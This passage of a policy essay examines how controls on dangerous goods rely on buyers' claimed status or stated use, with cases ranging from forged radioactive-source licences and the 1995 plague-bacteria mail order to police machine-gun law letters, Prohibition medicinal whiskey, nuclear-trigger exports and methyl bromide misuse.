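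Confirming the licence with its issuer solves only part of this problem. A seller who checked would discover if the company had forged its licence or raised the limit on a genuine one. But if the licence is genuine and unaltered, the issuer will confirm it to all three sellers unless somebody has told it about the earlier sales. Catching this requires a shared record of what each buyer already holds, which is why GAO asked for tracking as well as confirmation. Tracking would be hard to automate fully. NRC officials told GAO that licences are so complex that a computer could not easily work out how much more material each holder may acquire.

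The NRC's security rules count stored sources together only if breaching one physical barrier would give access to a Category 2 quantity. A site can therefore hold a Category 2 quantity in separately locked containers without meeting Category 2 security requirements. GAO asked the NRC in 2014 to reconsider this definition, and the NRC reviewed it in 2016 and kept it.

### Why the NRC refused to tighten the rules

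NRC staff recommended tracking Category 3 sources in 2009, before the last two tests, but the commissioners split two to two, so the proposal failed. After the 2015 test, the NRC wrote to the states about checking applicants, trained officials and set up two working groups. In 2017 its staff advised against tracking and compulsory confirmation because they thought the risk too low to justify the cost. The NRC strengthened its guidance on visits to unknown applicants in 2019, and GAO counts its recommendation on those visits as carried out.

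In December 2021 the commissioners overruled the staff on confirmation, though not on tracking, and ordered work on a rule. NRC officials told GAO in 2022 that they could immediately order sellers to telephone the regulator, but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. The commissioners then voted on the draft rule and again split evenly, with one of the five seats vacant. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that Chair Hanson and Commissioner Crowell approved the draft, while Commissioners Wright and Caputo approved only parts of it. In April 2024 the NRC announced the end of the project in *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024).

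Crowell (*Notation Vote Response Sheet*) considered the draft an appropriate answer to the weaknesses GAO had found. Wright (*Notation Vote Response Sheet*, 2024) saw "no evidence of any threat, vulnerability, or consequence" that would justify the extra work. Caputo (*Notation Vote Response Sheet*, 2024) objected that the rule would affect more than 4,000 licensees at a net cost of $23.1 million, with no measured benefit to safety or security. Caputo added that a task force of federal agencies had found no significant gaps that agencies were not already addressing. In Caputo's view, GAO's audits had found "isolated instances" of poor implementation and no fault in the rules themselves.

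That last point applies to the 2015 licence, which an official should not have granted, but not to the 2022 purchases, because the rules allowed a seller to rely on a copy. Caputo also noted that licensees had reported only one event involving a Category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. This is some evidence that such incidents are rare, but a seller who never contacts the issuer is unlikely to discover a forged licence, so successful frauds might not appear in the record.

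The NRC and GAO disagree more fundamentally about which harms count. When it sets security rules, the NRC considers deaths and serious injuries caused by radiation soon after an attack. GAO also counts evacuation, decontamination and the loss of buildings and businesses. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), experts generally agreed that a dirty bomb would be unlikely to cause the radiation injuries the NRC considers, even with a Category 1 or 2 quantity. If they are right, those injuries are a poor reason for treating Category 2 and Category 3 so differently. The other losses can be large. In 2019, a contractor broke open a source at a University of Washington medical centre in Seattle and released a Category 4 quantity. The building stayed closed until April 2021, and the total cost was $156 million.

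GAO compares the cost of central tracking and licensing for Category 3, about $27 million over ten years, with the $24 billion to $30 billion in damage that Sandia National Laboratories estimates one dirty bomb would cause. On those figures, the measures would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of one such attack in a decade by about a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody has published an estimate of how much they would reduce it. The effect may be modest, since the Department of Homeland Security office that studies these threats thinks employees with access to the material are most likely to attempt an attack, and checks on buyers would not stop them. Even so, the reduction needed is small, and in its 2017 analysis the NRC quantified the costs of tracking but not the benefits.

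### The rules in 2026

In September 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to track Category 3 sources and make sellers confirm buyers' licences. The NRC has since been revising most of its regulations under a May 2025 executive order, largely to reduce the burden on licensees. Its April 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), would ease security for the two highest categories. For example, licensees would no longer have to reinvestigate people with unescorted access every ten years. The NRC argues that these reinvestigations have never led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access. It plans to issue the final rule on 31 March 2027, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

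A second proposal, from May, would let users of portable gauges and certain other devices register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the rules, instead of applying for an individual licence. The NRC (2026) expects the whole package to save industry and regulators about $3 million. In October the NRC also proposed changing the quantities that anyone may hold without a licence. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) explains that the proposed limits come from a table written to decide which containers need warning labels. The NRC considers these limits closer to the actual risk.

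None of the three proposals includes, among its main changes, a duty to confirm Category 3 licences with their issuers.

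## What happens when access depends on who the buyer is?

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, obtained the bacterium that causes bubonic plague by mail order. He bought it from the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit repository in Maryland that sends freeze-dried microbes to scientists. Because the repository served laboratories, Harris presented himself as a laboratory. The repository's catalogue had been compared to that of Sears, Roebuck, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germ Library's Inventory Is Making Detractors Queasy* (1998).

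Under a status-based exemption, a supplier trusts a whole group of buyers, so it does not have to judge each buyer's intentions. It must still verify that each buyer belongs to the group and is ordering on the group's behalf.

### A borrowed permit

Harris worked for a food-testing laboratory in Ohio. The Las Vegas Sun's *FBI arrest two in Henderson* reports that he used the laboratory's state permit to have the bacteria delivered to his house. Both the laboratory and the permit were real, so looking up the permit would have revealed nothing wrong. Asking the laboratory's managers whether they had ordered the bacteria would have exposed him, and the delivery address might have too.

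A few days after ordering, Harris called the supplier to ask about the shipment. The employee who answered became suspicious and notified the authorities. Harris might have succeeded if he hadn't called, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Citizen Scientists Attract Attention of Authorities*. The vials still reached him, and federal agents arrived the next day.

Prosecutors then had trouble finding a suitable charge. Harris was first charged with receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail and a $2,500 fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Prosecutors were amazed that possessing such an organism was not illegal, according to a mailing-list summary of a Washington Post report, *PLA_gue Germ Terrorism* (1995). A 1989 law did forbid possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, but the government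 had to prove that purpose, which was much harder than proving that Harris had lied to the supplier. Harris said he was researching a book on biological warfare.

He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, and the government dropped two other counts of wire fraud and one of mail fraud, The Cincinnati Enquirer reports. In April 1997 a judge sentenced him to 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service. The judge barred him from obtaining or experimenting with infectious organisms except at an approved laboratory where he had a verified job. He also had to stop saying he worked for the CIA, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

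The fraud charge addressed how Harris got the bacteria, not the danger of his having them. Someone who obtained the same vials without lying would probably have committed no federal crime by keeping them.

### From letterheads to a register

The case prompted Congress to tighten the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Case Accusations Against 2 Men Dropped*. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 ordered the health department to list the most dangerous biological agents, now called select agents, and to regulate their transfer. Under the resulting rules, in effect from April 1997, a laboratory had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving a listed agent. The sender had to confirm that the recipient had a valid registration and employed the person placing the order. A designated official at the receiving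 laboratory also had to take part in the paperwork for each transfer.

That last requirement would have mattered most in Harris's case. He worked for the laboratory whose permit he used, so a check on his employment alone would have supported his story, but the official would have known whether the laboratory wanted plague bacteria.

The 1996 law covered only transfers. A laboratory that already had a select agent and never shipped or received one did not have to register. Congress changed this after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in autumn 2001, killing five people. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so prosecutors no longer had to prove a plan to use it as a weapon. A 2002 act extended registration to possession and use. The FBI now screens people before they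 get access, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture must approve each transfer in advance.

These changes meant that a laboratory's status was recorded on a government register rather than asserted by the laboratory itself, but they also hindered research somewhat. Some exemptions remained. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the agent or transfers it to a registered laboratory. Without this exemption, every hospital laboratory would have to register in case a patient turned out to have one of the listed diseases.

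### Law letters

A register is much less useful when the person making a false claim is entitled to be on it. This has happened repeatedly under American machine-gun law, which exempts purchases by police forces and other government agencies.

Federal law generally forbids anyone to transfer or possess a machine gun made after 19 May 1986. Government agencies are exempt. Since 1988 a regulation has also let specially qualified dealers acquire such a gun as a sales sample, because a police force may want to see a weapon before buying it. The dealer applies to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and encloses a letter, known in the trade as a law letter, in which a government agency asks for a demonstration. *United States v. Wendt*, a federal appeal judgment of March 2026 reproduced by FindLaw, distinguishes this from a purchase law letter, in which an agency states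 that it is buying a gun for its own official use.

Both kinds are attestations, in which a public official vouches for the need. Relying on them is reasonable if the official knows what the force needs and gains nothing from the sale. The second condition was not met in Adair, Iowa, where the official owned two gun shops.

### The police chief of Adair

Brad Wendt became Adair's chief of police in July 2018. The town had fewer than 800 residents and two full-time officers, including him. He wrote his first law letter 17 days after taking office, asking for a machine gun for one of his own shops. Over the next four years he wrote nearly 40 letters covering 90 machine guns, according to the Department of Justice's *Adair Police Chief Sentenced to 60 Months in Federal Prison*.

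Wendt bought some of the guns with his own money and registered them to the police department, after writing that they were for official use and not for resale. He bought one model for $2,080 apiece and sold two of them for $25,000 each. In total, he made $79,660 in profit on guns registered to the department. In other letters, he requested demonstrations, which let his shops acquire guns directly, including a .50-calibre weapon that he mounted on his own armoured Humvee. He also wrote demonstration letters for two other dealers, neither of whom demonstrated a gun to the Adair police.

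The prosecution could show that the letters made no sense as police business. In March 2022 Wendt asked for a demonstration of a model that the department already had, and two days later, before any demonstration, he wrote to buy three more. He asked for demonstrations of another model three times in eighteen months. His Facebook messages showed that he wanted to stop being chief but keep the power to write letters for his shops, and he discussed stockpiling machine guns before he retired.

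A jury convicted him on 11 of 15 charges, Fox News reported. Nine of the convictions were for making false statements, one was for conspiracy and one was for illegally possessing a machine gun. The judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison, less than the sentencing guidelines recommended, fined him $50,000 and ordered him to forfeit 15 firearms.

On appeal, Wendt argued that the court should have told the jury that the rules were ambiguous. The judges disagreed and upheld the convictions for conspiracy and false statements. Even if the limits of official use were unclear, Wendt had written that the guns were not for resale when he intended to resell them, and that his force might buy the guns it wanted demonstrated, when it had no intention of buying them.

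The possession charge was harder. It concerned an M60 machine gun registered to the police department, which Wendt took to a public shooting event that his business ran more than 50 miles from Adair. The law exempts possession "under the authority of" a local government, and the three judges interpreted this in three ways:

- The lead opinion found the phrase too vague to support convicting a police chief in this situation. It asked whether an off-duty officer with a machine gun in the car during a meal break would also be committing a crime.
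- A second judge thought Wendt had committed no possession offence at all, because the gun belonged to the city and managing the city's weapons was his job. Members of the city council had testified that taking it to a community shoot was within his authority.
- The third judge would have upheld the conviction. In that judge's view, an ordinary person would understand that letting paying customers fire a police gun at a private commercial event was not police business.

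The court therefore overturned the possession conviction by two votes to one, without a majority agreeing on why. Wendt's prison term stayed the same because the sentence for possession ran at the same time as the others.

Wendt was a real police chief, and his department was entitled to own machine guns, so verifying his status more thoroughly would have changed nothing. He lied about what the department wanted, and an outsider checking that claim would normally have asked him.

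### Dealers who relied on someone else's badge

A chief who owns a gun shop is unusual, but a dealer can get the same advantage by finding a willing chief. In Addyston, Ohio, a village of about 1,000 people, Dorian LaCourse was the police chief and only full-time officer. He signed demonstration letters for two licensed dealers in Indiana, Johnathan Marcum and Christopher Petty. He also ordered German-made machine guns in the department's name, using the dealers' money, to get round import limits. The Department of Justice's *Former Ohio Police Chief and Two Indiana Gun Dealers Plead Guilty* puts the total at about 200 machine guns, some of which sold for five or six times what the dealers had paid. LaCourse received more than $11,500.

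All three pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and LaCourse also admitted making false statements. He faced up to 15 years in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation, including six months of home detention, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Ohio Police Chief Sentenced*. His sentence was far lighter than Wendt's, though his case involved roughly twice as many guns. His guilty plea probably explains some of the difference. It may also have mattered that Wendt kept the profits, while LaCourse received a modest payment.

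Addyston had never authorised its police to buy any of these guns, so checking with the village government might have stopped the orders, though checking with the chief would not have. ATF had to approve every transfer, so it could also have noticed that a force with one full-time officer did not need to examine scores of machine guns.

Some prosecutions of this kind fail. In Frederick County, Maryland, prosecutors charged Robert Krop, who ran a machine-gun business, and the county sheriff, Chuck Jenkins. They alleged that Jenkins had written bogus letters at Krop's request between 2015 and 2022. WTOP's *Gun dealer indicted with Frederick Co. sheriff found not guilty* (2024) reports that Krop was acquitted in October 2024. The indictment against Jenkins was dismissed before trial.

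In Silverman Thompson's *Indictment Dismissed*, the sheriff's lawyers stress that the government had to prove an official knew writing the letters was a crime. They contrast the case with others in which chiefs took $1,000 to $2,000 a letter. They had an interest in drawing that contrast, but their point about proof is fair. Wendt's resales and messages, and LaCourse's payments, gave the jury or the prosecutors evidence of a motive. Without such evidence, an official who signs a dealer's letter as a favour can be hard to distinguish from one who had a mild interest in the gun.

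### Should ATF ask why the police want a gun?

ATF first responded by asking for more explanation. In January 2023 it wrote to all licensed dealers about what a law letter should contain, and that November it issued a standard form that dealers could use instead. In its presentation on the rules, ATF explains that samples are meant to generate orders from possible government customers. It advises that training, general familiarity with firearms and additions to a personal collection do not qualify. A dealer who wants several guns of one model must justify the number, for instance by citing the size of the agency.

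In May 2026 ATF proposed to reverse much of this. *Transferring Machine Guns Between Qualified Licensees* (2026) concedes that unscrupulous dealers or police can misuse the procedure. But it argues that the statute requires only that the dealer hold the gun under a government entity's authority, and does not call for close study of why the entity wants it. Dealers would no longer have to show that they could fill later orders or that they needed the quantity requested. The entity's letter would have to be on official letterhead, ask the dealer to obtain a particular gun, affirm that the dealer would hold it under the entity's authority, and include the signature and contact details of someone authorized to sign. ATF would then confirm with the signatory that the request was genuine.

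That confirmation would catch a dealer who forged a letter. It would not have caught Wendt or LaCourse, because ATF would have been calling the man who wrote the false letter. The proposal might also make such cases harder to prosecute. Wendt's convictions over demonstration letters rested on his statement that his force might buy the guns. If a letter no longer has to give a reason, a chief with no interest in buying could sign one without writing anything clearly false. Prosecutors would then have to rely more on the statute's word "authority", on which the appeal judges could not agree.

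Three gun-control groups, Everytown (2026), Giffords and Brady, oppose the change in a joint comment that also covers three other proposals. They accuse ATF of weakening machine-gun controls to benefit the firearms industry. ATF expects the rule to save dealers some effort but had too little information to estimate how much. The old wording was still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in July 2026, and ATF does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

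### Trade customers and explosives precursors

European controls on explosives precursors depend on whether the buyer has a trade, and millions of people can truthfully say they do. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) generally bars members of the public from having restricted chemicals above set concentrations. Member states may license private buyers up to a higher limit, but professional users need no licence.

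Great Britain has a separate scheme under the Poisons Act 1972, which covers certain poisons as well as precursors. Licences are available to private buyers throughout Great Britain, whereas in the EU a hobbyist's chances of getting one depend on the country. The two schemes are otherwise similar, and both exempt people buying for a trade, business or profession.

The EU definition of a professional user is somewhat stricter on paper than those in Britain and Northern Ireland, which require only that the purchase be connected with the buyer's work. Under the EU definition, the buyer must have a "demonstrable need" for the chemical in connection with their work and cannot be buying it to supply someone else. (Firms that resell it count as economic operators and have duties of their own.) But the definition expressly includes part-time farmers, whatever the size of their land.

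An EU seller must ask a professional customer for much the same details as a seller in Northern Ireland does, including the intended use, and then judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. The seller needs to repeat the check on a regular customer only once a year, unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. Britain introduced similar checks on business customers in October 2023. In both the EU and Britain, sellers must keep the information for 18 months and report suspicious transactions, significant losses and thefts within 24 hours. Online marketplaces have reporting duties too.

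A seller can check a private buyer's licence against an identity document, but much of the evidence about a business customer comes from the customer, as in Northern Ireland. Even looking up a company number shows only that the company exists, not that the person placing the order represents it.

A terrorist attack in Norway, which was outside both schemes, illustrates the difficulty. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in July 2011, had registered a farming company, rented a farm and bought several tonnes of fertiliser through the company. A seller asking today's EU questions might have noticed his inexperience or an odd quantity, but his stated trade would have matched his stated use for the fertiliser.

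There is little public evidence on how well the present checks work. The European Commission cites attacks with home-made explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. These attacks help to explain why the EU tightened its rules, but they cannot show whether the new rules work because they all happened before the current regulation began to apply in February 2021. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) gives a deadline of 2 February 2026 for evaluating the regulation, but the Commission does not appear to have published the evaluation.

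Member states also send the Commission annual figures on suspicious transactions, licences and inspections. These help identify countries where sellers report almost nothing, but they do not show how many false business customers went unnoticed. Finding that out would require someone to pose as a business customer, as GAO's investigators did with radioactive sources. Prosecutions have a similar limitation, because a person convicted under the Poisons Act of having a chemical without a licence may never have claimed to be a business. The conviction therefore may not show anything about how sellers treat buyers who make that claim.

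### Different failures need different checks

Harris claimed a status he did not have. Wendt and LaCourse had the status and used it for themselves or for dealers. Breivik's farming company met a description almost anyone could meet. A check that works against one of these kinds of buyer may be useless against another.

| Failure | A check that could expose it | A check that would probably miss it |
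|---|---|---|
| False status, as with Harris | Asking the institution whether it placed the order | Looking up a permit number that the buyer supplied |
| Genuine status misused or lent to others, as in Adair and Addyston | Comparing requests with the agency's size, and tracing what happened to the goods | Asking the official who signed the letter |
| Status too loosely defined, as with small farming businesses | Looking at the quantity and the customer's actual activity | Confirming that the business is registered |

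Some cases fall between these, such as GAO's sham companies, which had no real business but held genuine licences.

False status is the easiest of the three to deal with, because a seller can usually check it against a reliable outside source before shipping. Misuse of genuine status generally becomes visible only over time. Wendt's first letter might have looked unremarkable to someone who did not know he owned the shop, but the ninetieth gun for two officers should have raised suspicion. So someone has to keep all the requests in one place and have the power to refuse the next one.

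Loose definitions are mainly for lawmakers to fix, since a seller who applies one correctly will still let the wrong people through. If the EU narrowed its definition to exclude part-time farmers, it would stop some people who falsely claim to farm, but many real farmers would then need a licence to buy fertiliser. For larger or unusual orders, sellers could instead look more closely at what the customer does. This would leave most farmers alone, but sellers would need to know what an ordinary order looks like.

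## What happens when access depends on the stated use?

A use-based exemption allows something for one purpose and forbids it for another. As with explosives precursors, a seller can judge whether the stated purpose is plausible but not whether it is true. The problem is worse when goods pass through several owners, because the buyer may not know how the last owner will use them.

Regulators can ask buyers for a signed statement of purpose, limit how much each buyer may have, alter the product so that it suits only the permitted use, or track the product after the sale. The United States tried all of these during Prohibition, when alcohol remained legal for many purposes other than drinking.

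### Alcohol as medicine

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, selling and transporting intoxicating liquor only "for beverage purposes". The Volstead Act of 1919 regulated other uses through permits. Doctors could prescribe liquor, clergy could obtain wine for religious services, and manufacturers could buy alcohol for products such as dyes and fuel.

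The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) describes how doctors' permits to prescribe liquor worked. A doctor with a permit had to examine the patient, or use the best information available if an examination was impracticable, and believe in good faith that liquor would relieve a known ailment. No patient could have more than a pint of spirits every ten days. Doctors wrote the prescriptions on government forms and kept a record of them.

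Bad faith was hard to prove because doctors disagreed about whether alcohol had any value as a treatment. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* (2023) reproduces a doctor's 1932 note for Winston Churchill, who was recovering from an accident. The doctor certified that his recovery "necessitates the use of alcoholic spirits especially at meal times" and described the quantity as "naturally indefinite", with a minimum of 250 cubic centimetres.

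Congress tightened the rules in 1921 with the Willis-Campbell Act, which ended prescriptions for beer, restricted those for wine, and allowed each doctor no more than 100 liquor prescriptions in 90 days. At a pint each, that comes to about 50 gallons of spirits a year. A cap like this limits how much a dishonest doctor can release, but it doesn't establish whether a patient is sick.

Honest doctors resented the limits and objected to naming the patient's ailment on a form kept in a public file. Some refused to take out permits at all, and told patients who needed liquor to get it however they could. By 1931 the Commission had concluded that this resentment hurt enforcement more than the rules helped it. It recommended abolishing the fixed limits on amounts and prescriptions, and keeping the ailment in the doctor's own records, where an inspector could still see it.

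Pharmacies could abuse the exemption too. Some bought books of prescription forms that doctors had already signed and used them to cover ordinary sales. Others mixed their permitted liquor with bootleg liquor, which gave them extra stock that did not appear in their records.

The surviving figures below give some idea of the scale. The first two rows come from an answer to the British Parliament in Hansard (1922), the third from Time, and the last from a Prohibition Bureau announcement carried in the Waimate Daily Advertiser's *American Dry Laws* (1923).

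| Period | What officials counted | Gallons |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 1917, before wartime restrictions | Whiskey withdrawn from government-supervised warehouses | 83,590,951 |
| First year of Prohibition | The same | 5,484,125 |
| Calendar year 1923 | Whiskey withdrawn under permits | 1,696,360 |
| Fiscal year 1923 | Spirits that pharmacies dispensed on prescription | 1,369,862 |

Withdrawals of medicinal whiskey fell by more than two-thirds between Prohibition's first year and 1923, too large a drop to be explained by better health. Either much of the first year's whiskey was not used as medicine, or the new limits kept it from patients whose doctors would have prescribed it. Both explanations are plausible, and the figures can't distinguish between them because false prescriptions are counted the same way as genuine ones.

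### George Remus buys both sides of the sale

George Remus was a pharmacist who became a defence lawyer in Chicago. Early in Prohibition he represented many bootleggers. He thought they got caught because they planned badly, and decided he could do better. *The Rise and Fall of the Bootleg King* (Batchelor, 2026) explains that Remus moved to Cincinnati because distillers made and stored about 80% of American bourbon within 300 miles of the city.

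According to Whiskey University's *George Remus*, Remus bought closed distilleries to get the whiskey still in their warehouses. He also bought wholesale drug companies, which could lawfully supply medicinal liquor, and obtained government permits to withdraw the whiskey. The distilleries were officially supplying the drug companies, but Remus's employees hijacked the shipments so he could sell the whiskey illegally, mostly in New York and Chicago.

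Checking the permits would not necessarily have exposed Remus, since his distilleries and drug companies were real businesses. Normally a supplier has a reason to question an odd order, if only to protect its own permit. Remus controlled both the supplier and the customer, so neither had any reason to report the other. An official would have had to find out who owned the drug company and whether its whiskey ever reached a patient.

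Prosecutors focused on the later stages of the business, where the alcohol was plainly meant for drinking. In *Remus v. United States* (1923), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions of Remus and others for maintaining a "nuisance", meaning a place used for illegal liquor, at the Dater farm. Defendants who did not control the farm could still be guilty if they had helped to maintain the nuisance there. For this charge, prosecutors did not have to prove what Remus had intended when he obtained his permits. He also faced a separate conspiracy case, and spent a year and a half in the federal penitentiary in Atlanta and another year in an Ohio prison.

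The permit system also depended on officials who were often new, badly paid or corrupt. The Commission counted 184 men in the 48 state prohibition director posts between 1921 and 1925. By March 1926, courts had convicted 148 prohibition officers and employees of crimes, though some of the convictions were for drunkenness or disorderly conduct. In 1925 a grand jury in Indianapolis indicted a collector of internal revenue, among others, over the withdrawal of Jack Daniel whisky in what the Evening Star called a $1.8 million conspiracy. Remus testified to the grand jury and was not indicted.

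General Lincoln Andrews, who took charge of enforcement in 1925, proposed a more drastic change. By then the stock of medicinal whiskey had shrunk from 50 million gallons in November 1921 to 15 million, partly through evaporation. Time reported that the Treasury would ask Congress to set up a private corporation under federal control to buy all the country's medicinal spirits and manufacture more. Having a single supplier would stop bootleggers from buying distilleries to supply themselves.

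### Industrial alcohol

The most famous bootlegger dealt in medicinal whiskey, but bootleggers probably diverted far more industrial alcohol. Andrews told a Senate committee in 1926 that industrial alcohol was the main source of the bootleg liquor then on sale.

Officials required manufacturers to denature most industrial alcohol by adding substances that made it unfit to drink. If denaturing worked perfectly, sellers would not need to know why someone was buying the alcohol, because no one could drink it. Anyone was allowed to buy completely denatured alcohol without a permit.

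Many industries could not use completely denatured alcohol. They bought specially denatured alcohol, a milder version that required a permit because criminals could more easily make it drinkable again. Most diversion involved this version. Officials could not abolish it without closing the businesses that relied on it. They could check the company that first bought the alcohol, but tracking it through later sales would have required limits on trade and intrusive inspections that American businesses were not used to.

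Officials put several further restrictions on the trade:

- They gave more permits to established businesses and fewer to political favourites.
- They reduced the number of independent denaturing plants, few of which had been genuine businesses.
- From 1928 they set a national limit on production each year and gave each plant a share.

According to *Enforcement*, a chapter of the Commission's report, fewer than thirty companies were making industrial alcohol by then, at about fifty plants. This made supervision easier, but inspectors still could not keep up with the speed of modern plants and relied heavily on the owners' honesty.

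Diversion fell after 1926 but did not stop. For the year to June 1930, the Director of Prohibition estimated it at 9 million proof gallons (a measure that adjusts for strength) and a statistician estimated 15 million. The Commission warned that such estimates were largely guesswork, but even the lower one is several times the amount of whiskey withdrawn under permits in 1923. The tighter permits do not fully explain the fall, because bootleggers had meanwhile found better ways to distil their own liquor. As with methamphetamine, people who lost access to an exempt product found another source, and by 1931 illegal distilling was the main supply.

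Sacramental wine caused less trouble. There had been considerable diversion at certain times and places, but the Commission thought that no serious problem remained.

### Two hundred switches for one hospital

In the summer of 2003, Asher Karni, an electronics dealer in Cape Town, ordered 200 American triggered spark gaps. Hospitals use these high-speed electrical switches in lithotripters, which break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate nuclear weapons. American exporters needed a licence to send them to Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons. They needed no licence to send them to South Africa for medical use, according to Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005).

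The customer was in fact a Pakistani businessman, Humayun Khan. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005), Karni asked the manufacturer's French sales representative for a price. The representative told him that the switches required a licence and that he would have to certify that they would stay in South Africa and not be used for nuclear purposes. Karni at first declined to go on, but he agreed to look for another source after Khan replied that the need was "genuinely medical" and offered to supply information about an end user.

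Karni then ordered through a broker in New Jersey. His office told the broker that the end user was Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto, a large public hospital that might well need such a device. But the hospital had not ordered any switches. A doctor in its urology department told PBS's *Underground Market* that the switches had never arrived and that nobody there wanted them. The hospital did not have a lithotripter in its operating theatre until November 2004, more than a year after the order.

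The quantity was also implausible. The manufacturer usually received orders for five or six switches, and experts quoted in Fox News' *Arrest Ties Pakistan to Nuke Black Market* thought even the largest hospital would need only about half a dozen. Each switch can fire hundreds of thousands of times, so a hospital has no reason to keep a large stock.

A phone call to the hospital would probably have exposed the false claim, but the investigation began when an anonymous informant in South Africa started passing Karni's emails to American officials in July 2003. The manufacturer agreed to disable the switches before shipping them, and agents followed the first 66 to Cape Town and on through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. Seema Gahlaut, who studied export controls at the University of Georgia, told Mother Jones that without the informant there was a fifty-fifty chance that nobody would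 have discovered Karni's deals. Because the informant came forward so early, it is unknown whether the manufacturer would otherwise have questioned an order more than thirty times the normal size.

Agents arrested Karni on 1 January 2004, when he landed in Denver for a skiing holiday. That September he pleaded guilty to five counts of conspiracy and export violations, which also covered controlled oscilloscopes he had sent to Pakistan. The sentencing guidelines recommended 87 to 108 months in prison, but in August 2005 the judge gave him 36 because he had substantially helped the government. Prosecutors also charged Khan, who remained in Pakistan and denied importing parts for nuclear weapons.

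Investigators established where the switches went, but not what anyone planned to do with them. When PBS asked who in Pakistan wanted 200 nuclear triggers, Khan answered that a country like Pakistan "cannot order 200 bombs". This is a poor defence, because a weapons programme might want spares or parts for testing. Still, the order size was evidence that the hospital story was false, not proof that the switches were meant for weapons. Officials who look for false end-use statements about AI chips face much the same difficulty.

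### A permitted fumigant in the wrong building

Karni's claim was false when he made it. Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and cargo, can be harder to control after a lawful purchase than during the sale itself.

Methyl bromide damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the layer, developed countries agreed to phase out the gas by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The treaty exempts quarantine and pre-shipment uses, in any amount. Quarantine treatment is meant to stop dangerous pests from spreading to new areas. Pre-shipment treatment takes place within 21 days before export, to meet official pest-control requirements. Governments kept the exemption because traded goods such as timber and fruit can carry insects across borders, and suitable alternatives were not always available.

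The gas in an exempt cylinder is the same as the gas in any other, so under American rules, buyers of exempt stock certify that they will use it only for exempt purposes. Even a buyer who makes this attestation truthfully may have some gas left after the job.

In March 2015 a Delaware family fell seriously ill at a resort on St. John, in the US Virgin Islands, after the pest-control company Terminix fumigated the unit below theirs with methyl bromide. The two teenage children were in critical condition and suffered permanent neurological damage, according to the Associated Press (2016). The Environmental Protection Agency had banned residential use of the gas in 1984, long before the treaty's phase-out.

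The U.S. Department of Justice charged two Terminix companies under federal pesticide law with illegally applying methyl bromide. They agreed to pay $10 million in criminal fines, community service and restitution, and a court sentenced them on 20 November 2017, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *$10 Million to Be Paid By Defendants in Virgin Islands Methyl Bromide* (2017). The former branch manager, a certified pesticide applicator, pleaded guilty to four counts, according to the Department of Justice's *Terminix Virgin Islands Branch Manager Pleads Guilty to Four Counts*.

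The charges concerned where the companies used the gas, so it did not matter what anyone had said when buying it or whether the cylinders came from exempt stock. A supplier who checked the customer would have found a well-known pest-control business with a certified manager. Karni's supplier could have telephoned the hospital before shipping, but a similar call would not help a fumigant supplier if the buyer has not yet decided to misuse the gas, or has not told anyone.

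Officials have to look for this kind of diversion after the sale. A quarantine treatment normally involves a shipment and official paperwork, which an inspector can compare with the company's purchases. If a company buys 100 kilograms of gas and its records show treatments using 60, it should have the other 40 in storage or be able to explain where they went. The company could falsify its treatment records, but inventing a shipment would be harder because an inspector could check with the port or the importer.

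No such check appears to have caught the Virgin Islands branch in time. Investigators began looking only after the family was poisoned, and they found that the branch had used methyl bromide in 13 other homes between September 2012 and February 2015.

### Indirect evidence of purpose

Nobody can inspect a purpose directly, so a regulator has to ask what else would be true if the stated purpose were genuine. A hospital that wants switches for a lithotripter should have a lithotripter or be about to buy one. It should know about the order, and the quantity should fit the number of machines and how quickly their parts wear out. These facts are all available before the sale, and the hospital can confirm most of them without the dealer's help.

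Used parts can also provide evidence. When Iraq asked for a few triggered spark gaps, a type of switch, for its hospitals in the 1990s, it had to return each old one to get a new one. Mother Jones reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency was confident none went to other uses. This works well for a durable part that few hospitals need, but it would not work for a fumigant or a drink, which the user consumes. For those, an inspector can sometimes ask for empty containers or records of use.

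Sales across a whole market can also suggest that many buyers are lying, even when each purchase looks normal. During Prohibition, one state taxed malt syrup and wort, a liquid used to brew beer, but exempted certain uses in baking and medicine. Makers of sweets and breakfast foods said they needed these products too. When officials examined the tax payments, they found that such uses were tiny and that almost everything taxed went into beer. In one city, a federal grand jury noticed that liquor prescriptions had risen sharply without any apparent medical reason. Regulators can use such evidence to decide where to look, but it doesn't identify which doctor or customer is lying.

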